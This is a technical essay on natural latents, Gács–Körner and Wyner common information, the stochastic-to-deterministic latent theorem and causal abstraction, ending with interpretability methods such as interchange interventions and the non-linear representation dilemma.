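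It follows that a natural latent, which meets both conditions, is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Every other mediator determines it, and it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables must therefore determine each other. (The guarantee that one mind's concepts translate into another's rests on the same theorem.)

### The same statistic from both sides

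An exact natural latent is a minimal sufficient statistic of X for predicting Y, and of Y for predicting X. Suppose Λ = f(X) = g(Y) mediates between X and Y. Given Λ, the rest of X doesn't help to predict Y, so f(X) is sufficient. The minimal sufficient statistic of X for Y is itself a mediator, so by the theorem it determines Λ. Λ also determines that statistic, as every sufficient statistic does, so f(X) is minimal. The same argument with X and Y exchanged applies to g(Y).

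An exact natural latent is therefore both the minimal sufficient statistic of X for Y and the minimal sufficient statistic of Y for X. Conversely, if these two statistics determine each other, either one is an exact natural latent. It mediates because it is sufficient, and both observers can compute it.

For the cards, both statistics are the colour of the back. For the noisy pair of bits, the statistics are X and Y, which differ a tenth of the time, so there is no exact natural latent. The same test explains why only one of the two processes from computational mechanics had an exact natural latent. The past and future have the same minimal statistic only in that process.

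The two statistics can even differ in size. Banerjee and Griffith (2015), in *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information*, give an example in which X has two values, Y has four, and the two are almost independent. Each value of Y leads to a slightly different prediction about X, so the minimal statistic of Y contains nearly two bits. The minimal statistic of X contains one bit, and the mutual information is close to zero.

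Since the two statistics always share exactly I(X; Y) bits, the entropy of an exact natural latent, where they coincide, is the mutual information.

### Two kinds of common information

In 1973 Gács and Körner studied how many random bits Alice, who sees X, and Bob, who sees Y, can extract if they can't communicate but must end up with the same bits. We can find the answer by drawing a dot for each value of X and each value of Y, and joining two dots with a line if those values can occur together. Any variable that both people can compute must have the same value at both ends of every line, so it is constant across each connected piece of the drawing. The label of the piece is therefore the most informative variable they can both compute, and its entropy is the Gács–Körner common information. Alice and Bob can't extract more bits per observation by using many observations, even if they accept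 a tiny chance of disagreement.

Banerjee and Griffith found the same construction in at least four early works, starting with Claude Shannon's short 1953 note. Another is Robert Aumann's 1976 paper on common knowledge. In Banerjee and Griffith's example, the world is in one of four states. Alice can't tell state 1 from state 4, and Bob can't tell state 1 from state 2. If the true state is 2, both know that the state is 1 or 2. But Bob thinks the state might be 1, in which case Alice would think it might be 4. So Bob can't be sure Alice knows that the state is 1 or 2, and it isn't common knowledge. They have common knowledge only of whether the state is 3.

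A variable that is exactly redundant for Alice and Bob must be common knowledge in this sense, which is a very demanding condition. With the noisy pair of bits, either value of X can occur with either value of Y, so the drawing has a single piece and the common information is zero. Noise can also destroy existing common information. If each of Bob's cards has a 1% chance of getting a new back of random colour, the mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the Gács–Körner common information falls from 1 bit to 0.

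Wyner's measure, from 1975, approaches the problem from the other side. Two separate machines have to produce X and Y with the right joint distribution. They can't communicate, but they receive the same random bits and can add noise of their own. Wyner's common information is the number of shared bits they need for each pair, which he proved to be

C_W = min I(X, Y; Λ), over all mediators Λ

For the noisy pair, the best mediator is a fair bit W. One machine copies W to make X and the other copies it to make Y, each with a 5.3% chance of error, so X and Y differ 10% of the time, as required. W carries 0.873 bits about the pair, although X and Y share only 0.531 bits.

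Writing C_GK for the Gács–Körner measure, we always have

C_GK ≤ I(X; Y) ≤ C_W

The first inequality holds because Alice and Bob share at least whatever they can both compute. The second holds because everything X and Y share has to pass through the mediator.

| Pair of observables | Gács–Körner (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Wyner (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards with matching backs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
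| Noisy pair of bits | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Two-bit chain, at the start and ten steps later | 1 | 1.008 | 1.149 |
| Two Gaussian variables with correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0.737 | 1.585 |

An exact natural latent exists only when all three values are equal. Since both observers can compute the latent, its entropy is at most C_GK. Since it mediates, its entropy is at least C_W. The inequalities then leave no room for a difference. In the other direction, let K be the Gács–Körner label. By the chain rule,

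I(X; Y) = H(K) + I(X; Y | K)

If the Gács–Körner measure C_GK equals the mutual information, the last term is zero, so K mediates and is a natural latent. If Wyner's measure equals the mutual information, C_GK does too, so K is again a natural latent.

All of this appears in a 2015 paper by Banerjee and Griffith. They called a pair of variables X and Y saturable when the three quantities are equal, and proved that this happens exactly when there is a variable Q such that X and Y are independent given Q, Q and Y are independent given X, and Q and X are independent given Y. For two observables, these are the conditions for an exact natural latent in the version that allows the latent some randomness of its own. They also proved that a pair is saturable exactly when the entropy of the minimal sufficient statistic equals the mutual information. They traced parts of this to exercises in a textbook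 by Imre Csiszár and János Körner.

So the critics are right that, for exact natural latents over two observables, both the object and the conditions for its existence were already known. The mediator theorem goes slightly further than the inequality between the two measures, which only compares amounts of information. The theorem shows that every mediator determines the common part. But the proof for the exact case takes a few lines, and a specialist would probably treat it as an exercise.

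Banerjee and Griffith were studying partial information decomposition, not whether two agents' concepts must match. They found that measures of redundancy based on common information make some part of the decomposition negative when the variables that provide the information are independent.

They also noted that adding observables can only lower the Gács–Körner measure and raise Wyner's. So exact natural latents become rarer as the number of observables grows. Approximate ones also become harder to work with, because Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds get worse. They suggest grouping the data, for instance by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two observables of 500 rolls each.

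### Correlations between zero and one

Small changes to a distribution can break any of these exact conditions. The two-bit chain has no exact natural latent after ten steps, because the fading bit B is still weakly correlated with its starting value. But the permanent bit A is a very good approximate natural latent, with no redundancy error and a mediation error of 0.008 bits. Wentworth and Lorell generalize this example to systems in which part of the state almost never changes while the rest gets thoroughly mixed.

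A decomposition that goes back to work by H. O. Hirschfeld in the 1930s shows how far a pair is from the exact case. Huang, Makur and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference*, write the joint distribution of two variables with finitely many values as

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y) · [ 1 + Σ σᵢ fᵢ(x) gᵢ(y) ]

Each fᵢ is a feature of X and each gᵢ is the matching feature of Y, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is σᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1. Together, the fᵢ are sufficient for predicting Y, and the gᵢ are sufficient for predicting X.

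An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if every σᵢ is 0 or 1. If σᵢ is 1, the two features are always equal, so both observers can compute them. If σᵢ is 0, the feature is irrelevant. If σᵢ is strictly between 0 and 1, X and Y partly share information that can't be computed exactly from each one alone. The colour of the cards has a correlation of 1, and the noisy pair's only feature has a correlation of 0.8.

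Huang and colleagues wanted features that would serve many tasks when nobody knows the task in advance. They found that when X and Y depend on each other only weakly, several definitions of such "universal" features select the same ones, including definitions based on the information bottleneck and on Wyner's common information. These criteria were applied to one distribution, so their agreement doesn't show that different minds agree. But it gives a system that has to prepare for unknown tasks a reason to learn the features with the largest correlations, and that reason would apply to many systems.

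### The sum rule

A single identity connects the two kinds of error. As with the bottleneck, we measure the redundancy errors by I(Λ; X | Y) and I(Λ; Y | X), which don't penalise randomness in the latent. The chain rule lets us expand the information that Λ carries about the pair:

I(X, Y; Λ) = I(X; Λ) + I(Λ; Y | X)

It also gives two ways to write the information that X carries about Y and Λ together:

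I(X; Y) + I(Λ; X | Y) = I(X; Λ) + I(X; Y | Λ)

Solving each equation for its redundancy error and adding the results, we find that I(X; Λ) cancels:

I(Λ; X | Y) + I(Λ; Y | X) = I(X, Y; Λ) − I(X; Y) + I(X; Y | Λ)

This sum rule holds for any latent and any pair of observables. If the latent is an exact mediator, the last term is zero, and the total redundancy error is the information the latent carries in excess of the mutual information. Wyner's mediator has the smallest excess. For the noisy pair, its excess is 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits, or 0.171 bits on each side.

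If we make W slightly less informative about the pair, we introduce a mediation error of 0.064 bits, the shared information that W leaves unexplained, but the redundancy error falls from 0.171 to 0.102 bits on each side. The total of all three errors falls from 0.342 to 0.269 bits, which appears to be the lowest possible for this pair.

*Gaussian Natural Latents* presents the link between this trade-off and Wyner's common information as new, but the exact-mediation case was not. Banerjee and Griffith had already written Wyner's measure as the mutual information plus the smallest possible total redundancy error of an exact mediator. The series extends the link to latents that don't mediate exactly.

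### The trade-off for Gaussian variables

For two Gaussian variables we can write the whole trade-off as a formula. Let their correlation be ρ, between 0 and 1. If the latent is allowed a mediation error of m bits, let τ be the correlation at which two Gaussian variables share exactly m bits:

m = −½ log₂(1 − τ²)

The smallest possible redundancy error on each side is then

r = ½ log₂ [ (1 + ρ) / (1 + τ) ]

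A latent that achieves this is easy to build. Take a standard Gaussian variable Λ, and make X and Y by adding noise to scaled copies of it, with a correlation of τ between the two noises. The hard part is to show that no other latent does better, including latents that aren't Gaussian. This comes from Sula and Gastpar, who in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) solved a relaxed version of Wyner's problem in which the mediator may leave some of the dependence unexplained. Their formula for the smallest information such a latent can carry is

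½ log₂ [ (1 + ρ)(1 − τ) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + τ)) ]

Putting this into the sum rule gives the curve.

With a correlation of 0.8, the variables share 0.737 bits, and the curve runs as follows.

| Mediation error (bits) | Smallest redundancy error on each side (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.424 |
| 0.05 | 0.258 |
| 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 0.737 | 0 |

Leaving the first 7% of the shared information unexplained cuts the redundancy error by about 40%, and leaving more unexplained reduces it more slowly. But no latent can have all its errors below 0.159 bits, and this limit rises to about 0.21 bits as the correlation approaches 1.

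The redundancy error of an exact mediator grows as the variables become more alike, approaching half a bit on each side. But if the variables are identical, the error is zero, because either variable can serve as the latent.

In the coin example, the half bit comes from the extra data in the other person's run. Given the bias, Alice's and Bob's runs are independent, so the bias is an exact mediator. If Alice sees Bob's run as well as her own, she has twice as much data, which halves the variance of her estimate of the bias. This reduces her uncertainty about the bias by ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, however many tosses she started with. So the bias does not become an exact natural latent even with unlimited data.

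This error matters less as the runs get longer, because it stays at half a bit on each side while the information the observers share grows. With every bias equally likely beforehand, two runs of 1,000 tosses share about 3.9 bits, and two runs of a million share about 8.9. The error affects only the last digits of the estimate, which few users of the concept would care about.

The series also describes pairs of observers who can compare many features at once. Suppose the features are independent, and the correlations between the two observers' versions of them are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the latent may leave 0.143 bits unexplained, the best one tracks the first two features just closely enough to reduce the unexplained correlation in each to 0.3. It ignores the third because its correlation is already below that level. With a larger allowance, the level rises, and the latent eventually ignores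 the second feature too. So if correlations fade with distance, shared concepts should lose whole features one at a time, much as the summary in the Gaussian information bottleneck gains them.

Real observables are rarely Gaussian, as acknowledged in the series. The sum rule still holds for other distributions, but there is no general formula for the curve. Gaussian variables may also be an unusually hard case for natural latents. Any two of them with a correlation strictly between 0 and 1 have a Gács–Körner common information of zero, whereas many everyday concepts, such as whether an animal is a cat or a dog, divide things into separate groups.

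### Removing the randomness from a latent

A latent with its own randomness can satisfy the mutual-information conditions even if the observables don't determine it. For the cards, let Λ be the colour together with the result of a secret coin toss. Λ mediates between the cards, and neither card provides any information about it that the other doesn't, but neither player can work out the toss. Two such latents with different tosses don't determine each other, so the uniqueness result fails. Wentworth and Lorell call such latents stochastic. They call a latent deterministic if each observable determines it, at least approximately, so that H(Λ | X) and H(Λ | Y) are small.

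In the exact case, we can always replace a random natural latent with a deterministic one. Banerjee and Griffith take the argument from Csiszár and Körner's textbook, and it uses the same drawing of dots and lines as before. If a latent satisfies both redundancy conditions, the probability of each of its values is the same given x as given y whenever x and y can occur together. These probabilities are therefore constant across each connected piece, so the latent depends on the observables only through the piece's label. If the latent also mediates, we can replace it with the label.

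This argument fails when the conditions hold only approximately, because a single rare combination of values can connect two pieces. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a good stochastic latent always implies a comparably good deterministic one. One reader illustrated the idea with temperature, which affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person gets goose pimples. Neither observation reveals the exact temperature, but if both happen at about the same threshold, either one reveals which side of the threshold the temperature is on, and this coarser variable is nearly deterministic.

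Four months later they published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They first replaced the latent with a fresh sample from its distribution given one observable, which makes one of the redundancy conditions exact. They then looked for a latent whose three errors couldn't all be reduced at once, and merged any of its values that implied the same distribution for one of the observables. They expected to abandon stochastic latents almost entirely, and rewrote *Natural Latents* around deterministic ones.

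Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen worked through the proof as an exercise, hoping to improve its bound, and found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until they showed that one of the proof's transformations could increase the error without limit.

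They still believed the conclusion, partly because of numerical searches. For the noisy pair, the best deterministic latent they knew of is a copy of X, with a total error of 0.469 bits. This is 1.75 times as large as the best stochastic latent's error of 0.269 bits. Across all pairs of two-valued variables that Harwood and Gillen tried, the ratio never exceeded about 1.82, and searches with three-valued variables found nothing reliably higher.

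They couldn't turn this into a proof. One approach was to use only the simplest deterministic latents: a constant, a copy of X or a copy of Y. The best of these has a total error equal to the smallest of I(X; Y), H(Y | X) and H(X | Y). A commenter gave a counterexample in which X and Y are strings of random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are unrelated. The first half is an exact natural latent, but for long strings all three simple latents have large errors.

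Lorell settled the question in August 2026. He spent about a month using AI language models to write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. He proved that there is a constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values and any latent over them,

total error of the best deterministic latent ≤ C × total error of the given latent

The total is the sum of the mediation error and both redundancy errors. The first proof gave C = 1771, whereas the flawed proof had given 9. Another researcher had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture, and adapted Lorell's proof to establish that version. Contributors then lowered the constant to 698 and then 96, and one of them used GPT 5.6 to extend the result to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. An example with a ratio of 1.948 shows that C can't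 be much below 2.

The theorem has to use the total error. A stronger version would require the deterministic latent to match the stochastic one's mediation error and let only the redundancy errors grow. The AI model Claude Opus 5 used the noisy pair to show that this version is false. Consider a latent that reveals X 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits, and its redundancy errors add up to 0.005 bits. A constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, slightly above the limit. Any other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits in total, about 100 times as much as the stochastic latent. Revealing X more rarely makes this ratio as large as we like.

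The proved constant is still too large for the theorem to be much use in practice. A latent that takes only one value always has a total error of I(X; Y), so the theorem adds something only if the stochastic latent's total error is less than 1/96 of the mutual information. For the noisy pair, it guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 26 bits, but the two variables share only 0.531 bits. With a constant near 2, the theorem would be useful for much noisier concepts.

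Banerjee and Griffith had already defined the smallest possible total of the three errors for stochastic latents. They described it as the minimum distance to saturability and said it was hard to compute. They used it to measure how far a pair is from the exact case, but didn't compare it with the smallest total that a deterministic variable can achieve. That comparison seems to be new and is the hardest result in the theory of natural latents so far.

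Its importance is less clear. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell expected it to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on natural latents, but one contributor to the 2026 effort doubted that it mattered much to the wider programme. Lorell didn't write out the argument in prose because he considered it too ugly. He wants a simpler proof that constructs the deterministic latent explicitly, which would let researchers compute one from data.

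## Causal abstraction

All the definitions so far depend only on a probability distribution, so none of them distinguishes causation from correlation. In the noisy pair of bits, Y might be a noisy copy of X, X might be a noisy copy of Y, or both might be copies of a hidden bit W, each with a 5.3% chance of error. The joint distribution of X and Y is the same in all three cases, so the mutual information, both kinds of common information, and the errors of every latent are also the same. The cases differ only in what happens when somebody sets one of the bits by hand.

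| How the pair arises | Chance that Y = 1 after seeing X = 1 | Chance that Y = 1 after setting X to 1 | Chance that X = 1 after setting Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| W causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A structural causal model describes what happens in both situations. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and outside influences, and the model includes a probability distribution over the outside influences. If X causes Y, the equations are "X is the result of a fair coin toss" and "Y is X, flipped with probability 0.1". An intervention that sets X to 1, written do(X = 1), replaces the equation for X with X = 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

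Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a coarse one, under which interventions on one correspond to interventions on the other.

### Intervening and coarsening

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, defined the relation with two functions. One, τ, turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse model. The other, ω, turns each allowed intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i and every coarse state h,

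P_detailed( τ(state) = h | do(i) ) = P_coarse( h | do(ω(i)) )

An exact transformation must give the same result whether we intervene and then coarsen, or coarsen and then intervene. After heating a gas, we could work out the new motion of every molecule and then compute the temperature and pressure, or we could reason about temperature and pressure from the start. If the transformation is exact, both methods give the same answer.

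ω must satisfy two further conditions. Every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one detailed intervention, and if one detailed intervention extends another, their coarse counterparts must be related in the same way. To see why the second condition matters, suppose two quantities sum to zero whenever nobody intervenes. Setting one of them to zero lets the sum vary. Without the condition, a coarse model of the sum could represent doing nothing as "set the sum to zero", and setting one quantity to zero as doing nothing.

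### Total cholesterol

Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested this by assigning people to different diets. Some experiments found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues, following an example from earlier work on causal modelling, explain the conflict by saying that total cholesterol is made up of two kinds, LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it.

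Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's risk score is R = LDL − HDL. Someone with an LDL of 160 and an HDL of 40 has a score of 120, while someone with an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 80 has a score of 40, although both have a total of 200. If a diet adds 20 to the first person's LDL, the score rises to 140, but if it adds 20 to their HDL, the score falls to 100. Both diets raise the total to 220. A coarse model that uses only the total predicts a single score for do(total = 220), so it is wrong about at least one of the diets.

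If the score were R = LDL + HDL, the total would be a valid coarse variable. In general, for R = a · LDL + b · HDL, the total is valid only if a = b. When the two kinds have opposite effects, as in the first example, the difference LDL − HDL is valid instead.

Rubenstein and colleagues proved a version of this for many causes and many effects. If each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise, and every cause has the same total influence summed over the effects, then the average cause and the average effect form a valid coarse model. The individual causes can influence different effects. But the theorem only allows interventions that set all the causes together, all the effects together, or both.

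Setting total cholesterol is ambiguous in a model that also contains its parts. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) discusses this case, with VLDL as a third kind of cholesterol. If we raise the total while the equations for HDL and VLDL stay in force, LDL has to rise by the full amount. If we suspend the equation for HDL instead, HDL rises by that amount. So "raise total cholesterol" describes several interventions with different effects on the heart.

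### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argued that exact transformations are far too easy to find. Even two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other if all outside influences on each are fixed and no interventions are allowed, because each model then has only one possible outcome.

They gave another example that resembles the problem with the noisy bits. In one model, X₂ is a copy of X₁, and we may only set X₁. In the other, X₁ and X₂ have no connection, and we may only set both to the same value. If ω matches "set X₁ to 1" with "set both to 1", each model is a transformation of the other, even though only one contains a causal link. This is possible because ω is chosen separately from τ.

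In their replacement, called τ-abstraction, τ determines ω. We take a detailed intervention and list the coarse states still possible after it. If these are exactly the states in which certain coarse variables have certain values, the intervention corresponds to setting those variables to those values. Otherwise it has no coarse counterpart. For example, fixing LDL at 100 and HDL at 50 corresponds to setting the total to 150. Fixing only LDL at 100 leaves every total from 100 upwards possible, so it doesn't correspond to any intervention on the total. The definition also requires every coarse state to come from some detailed state. Finally, the two routes must agree for every setting of the outside influences, so choosing a convenient probability distribution can't hide a disagreement.

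A strong abstraction must also support every possible intervention on the coarse model. This excludes some sensible coarse variables. Suppose the detailed model contains an object's mass, speed and height, and the coarse model contains its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass leaves every pair of energies possible, so by the rule above it counts as no intervention on the coarse model, even though it changes both energies. Beckers and Halpern fix this by allowing only interventions that set all three detailed variables.

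Constructive abstraction, which they expected to be the most useful kind, is a strong abstraction in which the detailed variables fall into separate groups. Each coarse variable depends on one group, and the coarse model may omit some detailed variables. If the groups overlap, it may be impossible to set the coarse variables independently. For example, in a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, one coarse variable could count the black pixels in the upper half and another could count those in the left half. If the whole upper half is black, at least 2,500 pixels in the left half are black too, so the second count can't be set below 2,500.

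Researchers still have not agreed on a definition of causal abstraction. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, compared the main proposals and found that they differ on basic matters, such as whether a coarse model may ignore variables in the detailed model and whether it may drop or reverse causal links.

### Approximate abstraction

Few useful coarse models are exact. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) use the example of El Niño, a warming of the Pacific. Chalupka and colleagues had modelled it in 2016 with one coarse variable for wind and one for sea temperature, and the model's predictions were informative but not perfect. To measure the error of a coarse model, Beckers and his coauthors compare its result with the detailed model's result, translated into the coarse variables. They do this for every allowed intervention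 and every setting of the outside influences, and take the largest distance between the two results. Someone has to choose the measure of distance, and they say researchers who care about different variables will reasonably choose different ones.

In the cholesterol example, suppose R = LDL + 0.9 · HDL, and LDL can vary by 100 among people with the same total. R then varies by 10 among them, so a coarse model that predicts the middle of the range is off by at most 5. If R = LDL − HDL instead, R varies by 200, and any coarse model's largest error is at least 100.

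The largest error can be a misleading measure, because the worst interventions may never happen. Somebody could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan doesn't do this. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an average error, which weights the error from each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention by the probability of that way.

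These probabilities depend on who is acting. Suppose R = LDL − HDL again, and in one country 80% of the diets that raise total cholesterol by 20 do so by raising LDL and the rest by raising HDL. Raising the total then adds 12 points to the score on average. In another country, where the proportions are reversed, it subtracts 12 on average. Researchers in both countries could treat total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but they would disagree about whether it was harmful.

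The example of the corner of the room also connects causal abstraction with natural latents. After the strange intervention, one corner is no longer enough to infer the average temperature, so the redundancy condition fails, as does the coarse causal model. Both hold again once the gas has settled.

### Neither theory contains the other

Natural latents leave out information that causal abstraction needs. The noisy bits show this for approximate latents, and the playing cards show it for exact ones. The dealer might toss a coin to choose the colour of both packs, or might look at Alice's card and then choose a pack of the same colour for Bob. In both cases the colour is an exact natural latent of the two cards. But if someone swaps Alice's card for one of the other colour before the dealer looks, the colour of Bob's card changes only in the second case.

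Conversely, a valid coarse variable needn't be a natural latent. Suppose LDL and HDL have the same effects, so that their total is a perfect causal abstraction. Suppose also that each is independently high or low with equal probability. Knowing LDL then leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the total, because HDL could still be high or low, so the total fails the redundancy condition.

Mediation fails too. LDL and HDL are independent, but once we know that exactly one of them is high, either one determines the other. Exactly one is high half the time, so the mediation error is half a bit. The natural latent of LDL and HDL is a constant.

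The answer changes if we choose other observables in the same body:

- Two blood samples, one from each arm, both reveal the LDL and the HDL. Their natural latent is the pair of levels, which is finer than the total.
- Two arteries whose condition depends only on the total, and reveals it accurately, have the total as their natural latent.

Causal abstraction also depends on a choice of which outcomes the coarse model must predict and which interventions it must cover. In the natural latent framework, one chooses how to divide the world into observables, and neither choice determines the other.

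*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates a problem with testing causal models through a character called Sofia, who believes that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes as well. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too. She accepts his experiment only when A stays the same, so no experiment could prove her wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any way of matching real actions to interventions is circular in this sense if it satisfies four appealing requirements. The table at the start of this section is therefore a test only if we have settled, on other grounds, which actions count as setting X and nothing else.

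### Wentworth's early posts

Wentworth began with causal models. In posts from December 2019 and January 2020, he treated a coarse model as an abstraction of a detailed one if some class of questions had the same answers in both. These could include questions about interventions. One of the posts reviewed Beckers and Halpern's definitions. By the spring of 2020, he was defining abstraction by the information that stays relevant far away.

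The theory of natural abstractions also uses causal graphs, both for the layers in the telephone theorem and for the diagrams in the proofs about natural latents. But it omits causal abstraction's test by intervention, since neither mediation nor redundancy involves setting a variable. This makes the theory simpler and gives it a uniqueness theorem, which causal abstraction lacks. It also means that an engineer can't predict from the theorems about natural latents alone what will happen if they change a concept inside a network.

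### A bottleneck for causes

The causal information bottleneck combines the information bottleneck with causal abstraction. In *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) motivate it with an example in which mutations at four positions in a mouse gene may affect body mass. Laboratory mice are heavier than mice from wild strains and carry different mutations, so mutations that only indicate a mouse's strain still help to predict its mass. The ordinary bottleneck would keep these mutations, even though introducing one would not change a mouse's mass.

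Their version minimises

I(X; T) − β · I_c(Y | do(T))

where the last term is the average number of bits by which setting T reduces uncertainty about Y. Since T is only a summary, setting it means setting X to one of the values that T stands for, and somebody has to say how likely each value is. Simoes and colleagues give them equal weight by default. The effects of setting X can come from experiments or, as in their tests, from observations corrected for a measured common cause such as the strain.

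For the noisy bits, the result depends on why X and Y are correlated. If X causes Y, setting X is as informative about Y as observing X, so the causal bottleneck gives the same summaries as the ordinary one and starts to keep information when β exceeds 1.5625. If a hidden bit causes both X and Y, setting X has no effect on Y, and the best summary is a constant at every β.

Sufficiency carries over to causal effects. A minimal sufficient statistic groups values of X that lead to the same predictions about Y when we observe them. If we instead group values that have the same effect on Y when we set them, we get the coarsest variable that preserves every effect of X on Y. Like the statistic, it is unique up to relabelling. For R = LDL + HDL, this variable is the total, and for R = LDL − HDL, it is the difference.

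### Coarse and detailed variables in one model

Causal abstraction keeps the two levels in separate models. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) explains why putting them together is hard. It considers a list of numbers X, their average Y, and a later variable Z that depends on the average plus some noise. Once we know the average, the list doesn't help predict Z. The average doesn't help either if we already know the list, because we can compute it from the list. The paper shows that no causal graph of these three variables can represent exactly the independences among them.

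The same two independences define a natural latent. If Λ is an exact natural latent of X and Y, X doesn't help predict Y once Λ is known (mediation), and Λ doesn't help predict Y once X is known (redundancy). So unless Λ is a constant, no single causal graph can express both conditions without also implying independences that don't hold. This is why Wentworth and Lorell use separate diagrams for the two conditions.

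Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a set of independent factors that determine every variable, coarse or detailed. The history of a variable is the set of factors it depends on. They prove that two variables are independent for every choice of the factors' probabilities exactly when their histories have no factors in common. The theorem also covers independence given a third variable, which requires a more complicated definition of history.

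For the noisy bits, if X causes Y, the factors are X and the noise, so the history of X is part of the history of Y. If W causes both, there are three factors, W and two sources of noise, and neither X's history nor Y's contains the other. The distribution of two fair bits doesn't determine which set of factors is right.

If X is biased, the data can hint at which variable is the cause. Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.7, and Y is a copy of X with a 10% chance of error. X and Y then differ 10% of the time for either value of X, but they differ in 4.5% of the cases where Y is 1 and 21% of the cases where Y is 0. A model in which Y causes X can reproduce these numbers only if its error rate happens to depend on Y in exactly this way. Patterns like this can sometimes reveal causal direction without any intervention, if we assume that such coincidences are unlikely.

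### Finding algorithms in neural networks

Researchers can set any variable inside a neural network as often as they like, so networks are much better subjects for this theory than the climate or the blood. The Alignment Forum post *but where do the variables of my causal model come from* asks which of a network's weights one would have to edit to intervene on a high-level variable, and takes its answer from Rubenstein and colleagues.

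In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find understandable algorithms inside trained networks. They show that about ten existing methods, including activation patching, sparse autoencoders and activation steering, can be expressed in its terms. They also extend the theory to coarse variables that depend on overlapping sets of detailed ones, because networks often spread several features across the same neurons.

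The main tool is the interchange intervention. Suppose a network receives four objects and has to output yes if the statements "the first two objects match" and "the last two match" have the same truth value, and no otherwise. Suppose our hypothesis is that it computes the truth value of each statement separately and then compares them. We give it one input in which only the first two objects match, so the right answer is no. We then run it on a second input in which the first two don't match, and copy the part of its internal state that supposedly holds the first statement's truth value into the run on the first input. If the hypothesis is right, the network now represents both statements as false, so its answer should change to yes. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

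Distributed alignment search uses training to find which part of a network's internal state to swap, by looking for a rotation of the activations after which a few coordinates hold the variable. According to Zhang's survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), researchers scaled this method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, and found yes-or-no variables that the model used in a simple numerical task. The match between these variables and the model's activations held when they varied the inputs and the context.

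A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without a linearity restriction, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that the set of possible inputs is countable, each layer's state determines the input exactly, and each layer has states leading to every possible output.

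Roughly, this works because, if the state determines the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs, and store it in the chosen coordinates. After a swap, the map's inverse can select a state that makes the rest of the network produce the answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

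Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. With a linear map, accuracy on the matching task dropped in the last of three layers, and this drop had seemed to show where the network stored its variables. With a non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even for an untrained network, accuracy exceeded 80%.

They then tested language models on sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Ann". Non-linear maps matched the proposed algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, and also worked for small trained models that couldn't do the task. So perfect accuracy with a powerful map isn't evidence that a network uses the algorithm.

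However, the theorem shows only that a map exists, and that map may be too hard to learn from limited data. For one proposed algorithm, every kind of map trained stayed at about 50%, which the paper attributes to the limited capacity of the non-linear map.

The complexity of the map may also be informative. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy throughout training, but linear maps came close only once the model had learned the task. Training seems to arrange the information so that a simpler map is enough. This supports preferring simple maps, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

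### What would make one abstraction privileged?

Rubenstein and colleagues admit that they have no rule for choosing among the exact transformations of a model. The detailed model is an exact transformation of itself, and one can often coarsen a valid coarse model further. To support the natural abstraction hypothesis, a theory has to explain why different minds would choose the same coarse model.

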